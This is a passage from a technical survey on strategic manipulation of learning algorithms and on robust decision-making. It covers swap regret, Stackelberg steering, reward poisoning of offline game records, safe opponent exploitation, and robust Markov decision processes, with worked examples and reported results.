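Something is clearly wrong with the learner's play, though. Every time it played R, M would have earned 1 more. Swap regret detects this kind of mistake. It compares the learner's total payoff with what it would have earned by applying a fixed replacement rule $\phi$ to its own actions, such as "play M whenever you played R":

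$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(\phi(a_t), b_t) - u(a_t, b_t) \,\big]$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's action, $b_t$ is the opponent's action, and $u$ is the learner's payoff. In the example, swap regret is 450. Ordinary regret is limited to rules that replace every action with the same one.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan also proved that an opponent can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. The idea is to group the rounds by the learner's action. Suppose the opponent's average mixture in the rounds where the learner played $a$ is $y_a$. If another action did much better against $y_a$, the learner could have gained by swapping, so low swap regret means that $a$ is close to a best response to $y_a$. The opponent's average payoff in these rounds is then about what it would get by committing to $y_a$, which can't exceed its Stackelberg value. The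 same holds for every group, and so for the average over all rounds. A full proof also has to deal with responses that are only approximately best. In the example, the argument fails on the R rounds, because the opponent always played D in them and R is a poor response to D.

The problem requires at least three actions. With two, the only replacement rule that ordinary regret doesn't already consider is exchanging them. The gain from exchanging them equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second, and neither of these gains can exceed the ordinary regret.

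*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) also states the converse. A learner is non-manipulable if the opponent can do no better in the long run than repeat one fixed mixed strategy, and every non-manipulable no-regret algorithm must have low swap regret. Such algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does better in the long run against every possible opponent. Follow-the-regularised-leader, a family that includes multiplicative weights, is not Pareto-optimal in general.

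A non-manipulable learner can still be harmed, because an opponent can get about its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner by committing to the right mixed strategy. In the earlier example where the row player gains by committing, the column player's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2, even if the column player has low swap regret. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* adds that in some other games both sides gain when the learner is manipulable, so low swap regret can also lower the learner's payoff.

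Finding the best way to steer a learner can be computationally hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that in general-sum games against mean-based learners, it is NP-hard even to find a sequence of moves whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best. But this is a worst-case result about near-optimal steering. An attacker may be satisfied with much less, and the two-phase trick above took no heavy computation.

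An opponent has far less to exploit in a zero-sum game. Every extra unit for the opponent is a loss for the learner, so over $T$ rounds the opponent can gain at most $vT$ plus the learner's regret, where $v$ is the value of the game to the opponent. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives the example of a goalkeeper who leans towards the side that past kicks have made most rewarding. A kicker who knows this rule can alternate between strategies and gain from the goalkeeper's delay in adjusting. Under suitable conditions, the kicker's total extra payoff is of order $\sqrt{T}$, even when the goalkeeper's estimates are noisy, so the extra payoff per kick shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

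When there are several learners, an opponent may gain by varying its behaviour even if every learner has low swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows this for sellers whose pricing algorithms face a marketplace owner. The proof above sorts rounds by the learner's action, and with two sellers it would have to sort them by the pair of actions. But each seller's swap regret is measured over rounds sorted only by that seller's own action, so an action can be a good response on average across the rounds where the seller plays it and still be a bad one in the rounds with a particular pair.

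Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without requiring them to know what the owner wants. All the sellers must use these algorithms, which have to compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round. They prove that this computational difficulty is unavoidable in general, under a standard assumption about PPAD.

### Misinforming one's own agent

People can also exploit a learner by lying to their own learning agent, even though honesty seems the obvious choice when each agent learns to respond well to the others. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies this in games where users enter their private details into software, such as a bidding agent, that then plays for them.

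Suppose two firms each pay 1/2 to make one unit of a product, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both tell their agents the true cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36. If firm 1 tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, its agent produces 1/4. The other agent adapts by cutting its output to 1/8:

| Costs reported | Outputs | Real profits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
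| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

Firm 1's agent doesn't take into account that its output affects what the other agent learns. The firm does take this into account, and its false report makes its agent produce exactly what a Stackelberg leader would. Low swap regret in the other agent wouldn't prevent this, because low swap regret only keeps an opponent from earning more than the Stackelberg value. The last row shows the equilibrium when both firms choose their reports strategically, which leaves both worse off than if they had both reported honestly.

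Misreporting can also leave both users better off than honesty would, as in another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples. They also mention a companion paper on auctions, which finds that users gain by misreporting to their agents in second-price auctions, even though people bidding for themselves have no reason to lie there. In first-price auctions, people bidding for themselves normally bid less than they are willing to pay, but users do best to tell their agents the truth.

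### Learning slowly on purpose

An opponent who misleads a learner gives up some payoff now for a gain later, so the learner can discourage deception by delaying that gain further. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) analyses opponents who discount the future. They value a payoff $t$ rounds from now at $\gamma^t$ times an immediate payoff of the same size, perhaps because they may not be around to receive it.

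Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner ignores each response for $D$ rounds. Then lying can gain the opponent at most

$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

so the opponent will never give up more than this amount in a single round. To keep it below $\varepsilon$, a delay of $T_\gamma \log(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds is enough, where $T_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$ measures the opponent's patience. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner has to wait 70 rounds. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it has to wait 922.

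Delay makes an attacker's responses nearly honest, but an attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may still pick the wrong one to mislead the defender, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate small errors. Delay also slows learning. The simplest approach runs $D$ copies of an algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by $D$. For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues do much better by collecting responses in batches. With $n$ targets, their regret grows roughly as $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$, where $T_\gamma$ increases with the attacker's patience, so patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

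The method gives no protection against an opponent who cares about the distant future as much as the present, since $T_\gamma$ is then infinite. Gan and colleagues' attacker is such an opponent, because it considers only what happens after the defender has finished learning. Against such an attacker, the defender needs something like the committed plan in their paper.

### Recorded games with a false equilibrium

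An attacker who can edit the learner's records can mislead the learner without behaving deceptively. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who estimate a zero-sum game from records of past play and then compute its Nash equilibrium. The attacker changes only the recorded rewards, by as little as possible, to make its chosen pair of actions look like the unique equilibrium.

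Let $R(a_1, a_2)$ be the estimated reward of player 1, and let $(i, j)$ be the attacker's target. The attack works if, for every other action $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$R(a_1, j) < R(i, j) < R(i, a_2)$$

Each player would do worse by deviating alone, which also rules out any other equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, so any other equilibrium strategy of player 1 would have to be a best response to $j$, and only $i$ is. The same argument applies to player 2. The conditions are linear in the rewards, so the attacker can use linear programming to find the smallest changes that satisfy them.

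Wu and colleagues' first example is rock-paper-scissors, with one record for each of the five combinations that include rock. To make rock against rock the equilibrium, the attacker changes two records. The attacker raises player 1's recorded reward for playing rock against paper from −1 to 0.01, and lowers the reward for playing paper against rock from 1 to −0.01, a total change of 2.02. Both players then compute that they should always play rock, which is correct for the game in their data.

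An earlier attack, from *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), makes the target action look best whatever the other player does. This is a stronger condition than equilibrium, so the attack requires more tampering. The attack also needs records of every combination of actions, which the rock-paper-scissors data lack. On the largest simulated dataset for matching pennies, a game with two actions per player, the earlier attack had to change rewards by a total of 198, compared with 99 for the newer one.

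More data raises the cost of the attack but doesn't stop it. As the matching pennies dataset grew a hundredfold, the cost of the newer attack rose from 1.06 to 99.47. Some learners allow for error by considering every game within a margin around their estimate, but this may not protect them either. In a single-step game with rewards between −1 and 1, the attacker can still succeed with any margin up to almost 1/4, provided the records cover the combinations that involve the target actions.

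The attacker generally can't install a mixed equilibrium against a learner who allows for such a margin, because tiny changes in the rewards change the probabilities. This does little to protect players in games like rock-paper-scissors, where the pure strategies that an attacker can install are the most exploitable. The players also wouldn't notice the problem by computing their exploitability from the same records, because always playing rock has an exploitability of 0 in the game they have learned and 1 in the real game.

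## Whether an adaptive opponent calls for an equilibrium strategy

An opponent can steer a learner only if the learner reacts to what the opponent does. An equilibrium strategy comes from the rules and payoffs of the game, so it stays the same however the opponent has behaved. The usual argument for playing one is that it also gives the best guarantee available. The argument has four premises:

1. The opponent can find a best response to whatever the learner plays.
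2. The players' interests are exactly opposed, or the learner cares only about its worst case.
3. The game that the learner has modelled is the one it is really playing.
4. The learner's policy class, meaning the set of policies it can represent, includes the equilibrium strategy.

For two-player zero-sum games the proof takes a few lines. Let $u(x, y)$ be the learner's expected payoff when it plays $x$ and the opponent plays $y$, and let $(x^*, y^*)$ be a Nash equilibrium. Neither player gains by deviating, so for every $x$ and $y$

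$$u(x, y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*, y)$$

The right-hand inequality means that $x^*$ earns at least $v = u(x^*, y^*)$ against every opponent. The left-hand inequality means that any other strategy earns at most $v$ against $y^*$, so no strategy can guarantee more than $x^*$ does.

The guarantee holds against any opponent, including one that can't find a best response, but whether it is useful depends on the opponent's skill. Against a best response, a policy gets a payoff of $v$ minus its exploitability, so a learner who always faces best responses maximises its payoff by minimising its exploitability. Against other opponents, maximising payoff and minimising exploitability can conflict.

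### Opponents who don't find a best response

Suppose again that 90% of attacks in the two-site game go to site A. A defender who guards A with probability $p$ loses $0.9 \times 2(1-p) + 0.1p = 1.8 - 1.7p$ on average. If $p$ is at least 2/3, the worst case is an attacker who always attacks B, and the average loss is then $p$.

| Probability of guarding A | Loss if 90% of attacks go to A | Worst-case loss |
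|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (equilibrium) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Equilibrium play gives the defender 0.57 less per attack than always guarding A, which is a large loss if the attacker never adapts. Davis (2015) objects that exploitability does not account for how likely the worst case is, and cites extensive evidence that it can correlate poorly with actual match results.

The likelihood of the worst case depends largely on the attacker's access to the policy. The attackers who beat KataGo could practise against a frozen copy, but a poker player who plays a program for 20 hands can't.

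Suppose the attacker keeps to its old habits with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise best-responds. Raising $p$ above 2/3 then changes the expected loss by $-1.7\lambda + (1-\lambda) = 1 - 2.7\lambda$ per unit of $p$. The defender should therefore stay at the equilibrium mix if $\lambda$ is below 10/27, or about 37%, and always guard A if $\lambda$ is higher.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, call the solution to this kind of problem a restricted Nash response. If $\hat{y}$ is the learner's model of the opponent, the learner solves

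$$\max_x \; \Big[\, \lambda\, u(x, \hat{y}) + (1-\lambda) \min_y u(x, y) \,\Big]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is a best response to the model. An ordinary equilibrium solver can find the solution in a modified game, which *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes as two copies of the original. A chance move that only the opponent sees picks the copy, and the opponent must follow the model in one copy but plays freely in the other.

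A restricted Nash response is also the best strategy against the model among all strategies that are at least as safe. A strategy with an equal or better worst case that did better against the model would score higher on the formula above, but the restricted Nash response already has the highest possible score.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. One of the opponents was A60, a weak program left over from a failed experiment. They compared a near-equilibrium program with two strategies built to beat A60: an approximate best response, and a restricted response with its exploitability held to about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand in a simplified version of the game. These are their winnings in the same unit:

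| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| Restricted response | 582 | 7 |
| Best response | 2,170 | −472 |

The best response to A60 won over 20 times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, but lost heavily to all seven other opponents. Best responses built for six other opponents all lost to A60, even though A60 was a weak player. The restricted response gave up most of the possible gain against A60 and roughly broke even against the others, so it would be a poor choice for a player who seldom meets A60.

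The researchers also built an adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did against two competition programs that it wasn't designed for. A similar player that chose among best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose up to its allowance in every round, so an opponent who lures the learner away from equilibrium can profit repeatedly. Safe exploitation prevents this by requiring the learner to earn at least the value of the game on average over all rounds. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that a learner can sometimes exploit an opponent under this requirement, which disproves Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier conjecture that none could.

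Their idea, as Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain it, is to keep a running balance of the opponent's gifts. A gift is a move that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy. The balance $k_t$ starts at zero. In round $t$ the learner may play any strategy $x_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. After seeing the opponent's action $b_t$, it updates the balance:

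$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, b_t) - v$$

The balance can't become negative, because $x_t$ never earns less than $v - k_t$. Adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives the learner a total expected payoff of $Tv$ plus the final balance, which is at least $Tv$. The payoff $u(x_t, b_t)$ averages over the learner's own random draws, so a lucky draw doesn't count as a gift.

The two-site game has no gifts, because the equilibrium defender loses 2/3 whichever site the attacker chooses, which makes both attacks best responses. A defender who wants to exploit the 90% pattern must therefore risk doing worse than the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors also has no gifts.

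If we add a site C, where the defender loses only $\tfrac16$ from an unguarded attack, the equilibrium strategy never guards it. An attacker who goes there gives the defender a gift of $\tfrac23 - \tfrac16 = \tfrac12$. Always guarding A has an exploitability of $\tfrac13$, which is less than the gift, so the defender can safely guard A in the next round. Even if the attacker then goes to B, the defender loses $\tfrac16 + 1 = \tfrac76$ over the two rounds, less than the $\tfrac43$ it would expect to lose at equilibrium.

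In poker the learner may not see enough to tell how large a gift was, so it has to assume the smallest gift consistent with its observations. Large games also lack a known equilibrium strategy to start from. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the learner's starting strategy. The learner can then exploit mistakes without lowering its original guarantee, though that guarantee may be well below the value of the game.

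Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, return to a fixed allowance per round but check it differently. Their program identifies actions that the opponent takes significantly more or less often than an equilibrium player would, and computes restricted responses to those deviations. It calculates each response's exact exploitability before using it, and rejects any response that exceeds the allowance. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the gain but can't increase the risk. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit, including to strategies the learner plays only to gather information.

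Li and Huang gave the program an allowance of 0.15 chips per hand in Leduc hold'em. In 800-hand matches against 24 flawed opponents, its average gain by the end was 0.21 chips per hand, out of a possible 1.17. A simpler program that played a best response to the same model half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise gained slightly more, 0.23, but its exploitability reached 2.04. Mixing equally only halves the best response's exploitability, which can be close to the game's maximum.

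The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to an opponent who played badly on purpose and then switched to a best response, compared with 1.25 chips per hand without the allowance.

The method's main weakness is that it needs a lot of evidence. Against 12 opponents that deviated slightly in many situations instead of making one obvious mistake, the program exploited only one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. The exact check also requires a game small enough to search completely.

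### Interests that are not exactly opposed

In a zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt the learner only by gaining, and if both are playing equilibrium strategies, the opponent can't gain by departing from equilibrium. In a general-sum game, an opponent can hurt the learner without gaining, so an equilibrium strategy may guarantee very little. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends.

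| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In one equilibrium, both drivers swerve 90% of the time and expect a payoff of −0.1. If the learner plays this mix, the other driver can always go straight and still expect −0.1, but the learner's expected payoff falls to $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-10) = -1.9$. The learner could have guaranteed −1 by always swerving. In another equilibrium, the learner always goes straight and the other driver always swerves. Always going straight guarantees the learner only −10, and it would guarantee even less if the crash were worse.

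In Chicken, an opponent who studies the learner and best-responds is no reason to play the 90% equilibrium mix either. If the learner visibly commits to going straight, the opponent's best response is to swerve, and the learner gets 1. The equilibrium mix, the strategy with the best worst case and the best commitment are therefore all different in Chicken, whereas in a finite two-player zero-sum game a single strategy can be all three.

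Ganzfried's second example is a security game with three targets, where the defender's equilibrium payoff is −0.96. The attacker is indifferent among the targets, but if it always attacks the first one, a defender playing its equilibrium strategy gets −3.06. A defender who instead maximises its worst-case payoff guarantees itself −0.96 against every attacker, the same as its equilibrium payoff.

A learner who cares only about its worst case can still use the equilibrium argument, but it has to replace the opponent's real payoffs with the negative of its own and solve the resulting zero-sum game. This is often too pessimistic, since few opponents would crash a car just to hurt someone. Ganzfried proposes a compromise, the safe equilibrium, in which the opponent tries to hurt the learner with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise best-responds. In Chicken, the learner keeps to the 90% mix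 if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1 and always swerves if it is above. A safe equilibrium exists in every finite game, but computing one is PPAD-hard, as is computing a Nash equilibrium.

With three or more players, the others may also form a coalition. In the earlier game of heads or tails, where a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them 1, no strategy guarantees an average payoff above −1, because the other two may match each other every time. But if the opponents randomise independently and the player knows their probabilities, the player always has a reply that earns at least 0 on average.

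These two numbers would be equal if the minimax theorem held here, but they differ. The theorem applies again if the player treats the other two as a single opponent who can coordinate, which gives a value of −1. If the others aren't working together, a player who prepares for that coalition may forgo a much higher payoff.

Coordination can also protect players. Feige, Feldman and Tennenholtz consider an agent that plays on behalf of everyone except one independent player. They prove that, whether or not the independent player is rational, the agent can guarantee each player it represents at least her minimax value, the lowest payoff the others could hold her to if she knew their strategy.

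### Adversaries that sabotage themselves

Worst-case reasoning is useless when the players share a reward. Developers may still want to train a cooperative policy against an adversary, because a policy trained only with copies of itself can fail with an unfamiliar partner. But an adversary rewarded for lowering the team's score can easily do so by not cooperating.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage. In the paper's example, the learner chooses a row of the table, the adversary chooses a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

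| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary adversary always plays E. The learner then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. Lauffer and colleagues instead require the adversary's policy $\sigma$ to be a best response to at least one policy that the learner could have played:

$$\min_{\sigma} \; u(\pi, \sigma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sigma \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

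The requirement rules out E, which is never a best response. If the learner plays A, the adversary can still play D, because D is a best response to a partner who plays B. The learner ends up mixing A and B equally in response, which earns at least 0.5 with any rational partner. In a two-player zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing, because the most harmful strategy is already a best response to the learner's own policy.

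Enforcing the requirement directly is difficult, so their algorithm, rational policy gradient, adds a third agent called a manipulator:

1. The adversary plays a separate copy of the game with the manipulator and learns only to maximise its own reward there.
2. The manipulator predicts how its own behaviour will change the adversary's next learning step.
3. It adjusts its behaviour so that the updated adversary will do badly with the learner.
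4. After training, the developers discard the manipulator.

The adversary therefore learns a sensible way to play with somebody, but one that doesn't suit the learner.

Lauffer and colleagues tested a policy against a rational adversary in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together in a small kitchen. The policy, trained by self-play, scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. It relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary moved anticlockwise. This is a real weakness because a well-meaning partner might also move anticlockwise.

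In a coin-collecting game, one rational attack reduced the average reward of a self-play policy from 0.98 to 0.16. A policy trained with a version of the new method scored at least 0.84 against both rational attacks in the test. However, the self-play policy still scored 0.96 against the other rational attack, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed its serious weakness. A high score against a single attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The algorithm is also not guaranteed to converge to rational strategies.

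Requiring the adversary to be rational also leaves some worst-case pessimism in place. In Chicken, going straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, so the rational adversary always goes straight and the learner learns to always swerve. The requirement also excludes opponents who would accept a loss to cause harm, so the method is better suited to preparing for unfamiliar partners than for saboteurs.

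### Missing actions and visible random draws

An equilibrium guarantee covers only the game that the learner solved. Small errors in the payoffs weaken it by a limited amount. If every payoff in the model is within $\delta$ of the true one, a strategy that guarantees $\hat{v}$ in the model guarantees at least $\hat{v} - \delta$ in the true game. The model's value $\hat{v}$ is itself at least $v - \delta$, where $v$ is the value of the true game, so the learner is guaranteed at least $v - 2\delta$. An attacker who can corrupt the learner's records can make $\delta$ so large that this bound is of little use.

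Leaving an action out of the model can do far more damage. Suppose site C is worth 1.5 instead of 1/6, and the defender has left it out of the model. The equilibrium strategy for sites A and B never guards C, so an attacker who goes there does damage of 1.5 every time. If the defender had included C, it would have guarded A, B and C 54%, 8% and 38% of the time and lost 0.92 per attack. The strategy it used therefore has an exploitability of 0.58 in the real game, even though its exploitability in the model is zero.

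The exact-card poker bot had this problem with unfamiliar bets, which it translated into similar ones it knew. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* instead has the program solve the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included. This did much better than translation, and repeating it as the hand went on made the program far less exploitable. The method was a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top humans at two-player no-limit hold'em. But it relies on the rules of poker, which define exactly what an unfamiliar bet does. A spam filter has no such rules for a trick its developers never thought of.

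The model can also be wrong about what the opponent sees. If the attacker can see the guard, the equilibrium strategy is to stay at A, and the loss rises from 2/3 to 1. The argument for equilibrium play still holds, but the defender has to solve the game in which the attacker sees the guard. Randomising in software can fail in the same way, because an attacker who can work out the seed of a random number generator can predict every draw.

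Rudolph and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning algorithms can't represent a mixed strategy, one that randomises between actions, because they learn the value of each action and take the best one. In rock-paper-scissors, any policy these algorithms produce is as exploitable as possible, however long they train.

When the defender can't play the equilibrium strategy, the closest available policy isn't always the best substitute. Suppose the guard's rota allows only two schedules, with the guard at A either 50% or 90% of the time. The 50% schedule is closer to the equilibrium's 67%, but the defender loses an average of 1 per attack if the attacker always goes to A. With the 90% schedule, the average loss is at most 0.9 per attack, whatever the attacker does.

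## Robust optimisation over a fixed set of threats

A designer who thinks some attacks are impossible can leave them out and prepare for the worst of the rest. This is robust optimisation, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to a 1973 paper by Soyster. It solves

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{z \in Z} \; \ell(x, z)$$

where $x$ is the decision, $z$ is whatever the designer doesn't control and $\ell$ is the loss. The uncertainty set $Z$ contains every $z$ that the decision has to withstand. The designer fixes it in advance and doesn't need to know how likely its members are. The guarantee covers nothing outside $Z$.

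In the two-site game, let $z = q$, the share of attacks that go to site A. A defender who guards A with probability $p$ loses $2q(1-p) + (1-q)p$ on average. Suppose the designer assumes that at least half of attacks hit A. The loss is linear in $q$, so the worst case is at one end of the range, either $1 - p/2$ (at $q = \tfrac12$) or $2(1-p)$ (at $q = 1$). Both fall as $p$ rises, so the robust choice is to guard A all the time, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 0.5 over the assumed range. But an attacker who always goes to B ($q = 0$) is outside that range and inflicts a loss of 1.

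As the designer lowers the assumed minimum share, always guarding A remains the robust choice until the minimum reaches 1/3, the attacker's equilibrium share. Below 1/3, the robust choice is the equilibrium mix, and its worst-case loss stays at 2/3 as the set of threats grows. When the set contains every strategy the attacker has, robust optimisation is the same problem for the defender as finding an equilibrium strategy.

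A threat set that is too large also increases the defender's losses. If attackers split their attacks evenly, a defender who prepared for every possible share loses 2/3 per attack, while one who assumed a share of at least half loses only 1/2. Including threats that don't exist increases the loss further. If the defender also prepares for attacks on the earlier site C, worth 1.5, when no attacker can reach it, the average loss per attack on A or B rises from 2/3 to 0.92.

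### Uncertain probabilities

Kuhn and colleagues note that robust optimisation can be overly conservative because it treats everything in the set equally and looks only at the worst case. Distributionally robust optimisation instead takes the worst case over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions:

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(x, z)\big]$$

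The assumption about the share of attacks on A was already of this kind, since $q$ is a probability distribution over two sites. More often, the designer starts from the distribution in past records and includes every distribution within some radius of it. With a radius of zero, the problem is ordinary minimisation of the average loss on the records. A larger radius makes the decision more cautious. If 90% of recorded attacks went to A and the true share may differ by up to $r$, always guarding A keeps the loss to at most $0.1 + r$. This policy is the robust choice until $r$ reaches about 0.57, and the equilibrium mix is the robust choice for larger $r$.

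The choice of distance measure also affects which threats the set includes. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the ratios between the probabilities in two distributions. It is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to an event absent from the records. If nobody has attacked site C, a set based on this divergence excludes attacks on C, however large its radius. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance don't have this restriction. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

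Designers often choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that standard formulas for this radius can be conservative, and calibrates both the centre and the radius from data instead.

But a radius chosen this way only allows for sampling error. With 1,000 records, 90% of them attacks on A, a 95% interval for the share of attacks on A extends about 0.02 either side. An attacker who studies the policy and switches to B cuts that share from 0.9 to 0. A million more records of the old behaviour would shrink the radius without protecting the defender against this switch.

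### Robust decision processes

When a policy makes many decisions in a row, the uncertainty is often about how the world responds to each one. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state $s'$ depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$, with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that $P$ belongs to an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and looks for the policy

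$$\arg\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $R(s, a, s')$ received at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later rewards less weight. Researchers call the imaginary opponent who picks $P$ "nature". *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the first efficient methods to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. They solve the robust Bellman equation

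$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P(\cdot \mid s,a) \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s)$ is the best total reward that a policy can guarantee from state $s$. The algorithm starts with any guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side to every state, an operation called a backup. Each round of backups multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 44 rounds to reduce the error a hundredfold.

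The equation is correct only if nature can choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This condition is called sa-rectangularity because the set of possible transition probabilities is then a product of smaller sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Under the weaker condition of s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may constrain one another. The maximum in the equation is then over mixed strategies instead of single actions, and the best policy may have to randomise.

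Rectangularity makes the problem tractable by splitting one large worst-case problem into many small ones. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof in which only one state pays a reward and nature tries to delay each return to it. The constraints link the states so that nature's best choice would be a tour that visits every state once before returning, and deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-hard. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément and Si, 2024) shows that the two rectangular types of uncertainty set are the only ones that work with Bellman equations in general.

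### A backup with two possible models

A simplified version of an example in Grand-Clément's notes shows how much the type of set matters. A van leaves its depot every morning by the north road or the south road. A landslide has closed one of them, but the driver doesn't know which. In the first transition model, the delivery is late by the north road and on time by the south road. The second model reverses this. An on-time delivery is worth 1 and a late one is worth 0, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day.

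Suppose the depot's current estimated value is 2. A punctual delivery then gives a total of $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, and a late one gives 1.8.

- With an sa-rectangular set, nature uses the first model for the north road and the second for the south road. Both actions are worth 1.8, so the backup gives 1.8.
- With an s-rectangular set, nature has to pick one model for both roads before the driver's random choice. The driver can toss a coin, and the backup gives $\tfrac12 \times 2.8 + \tfrac12 \times 1.8 = 2.3$.

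Repeated backups converge to 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. The first value is far too pessimistic because nature has closed both roads at once, which is impossible under either model.

The second value is also too low if the same road stays closed. The driver could choose a road by coin toss on the first day, learn which one is closed and arrive on time every day after that, for a total of $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$. The value of 5 is right only if nature can close a different road each morning, so that the driver learns nothing useful.

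Rectangular sets can thus allow implausibly harsh conditions at every step. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with attacks that have a fixed limit at each step, under which a strong wind could reverse direction from one moment to the next.

This hostility is more reasonable when there is a real opponent. Grand-Clément shows that an sa-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the opponent moves after seeing the learner's action, and a convex s-rectangular problem to one in which both move at once. If an opponent can choose any mixed strategy in each state, the resulting transition probabilities form an s-rectangular set, and the robust policy is an equilibrium strategy of the zero-sum game. Rectangularity is therefore a better model of an opponent who acts at every step than of a fixed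 but unknown fact, such as how slippery a floor is.

### Less conservative sets

Much recent work tries to rule out implausible combinations without making the problem intractable. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* gives nature one budget $\kappa$ per state to share among the actions:

$$\sum_a d_a\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \kappa$$

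Here $\hat{P}$ is the estimated model and $d_a$ measures the distance from it. If nature uses most of the budget to make one road worse, it has little left for the other. The paper reduces each backup to a small number of simpler problems that are quick to solve.

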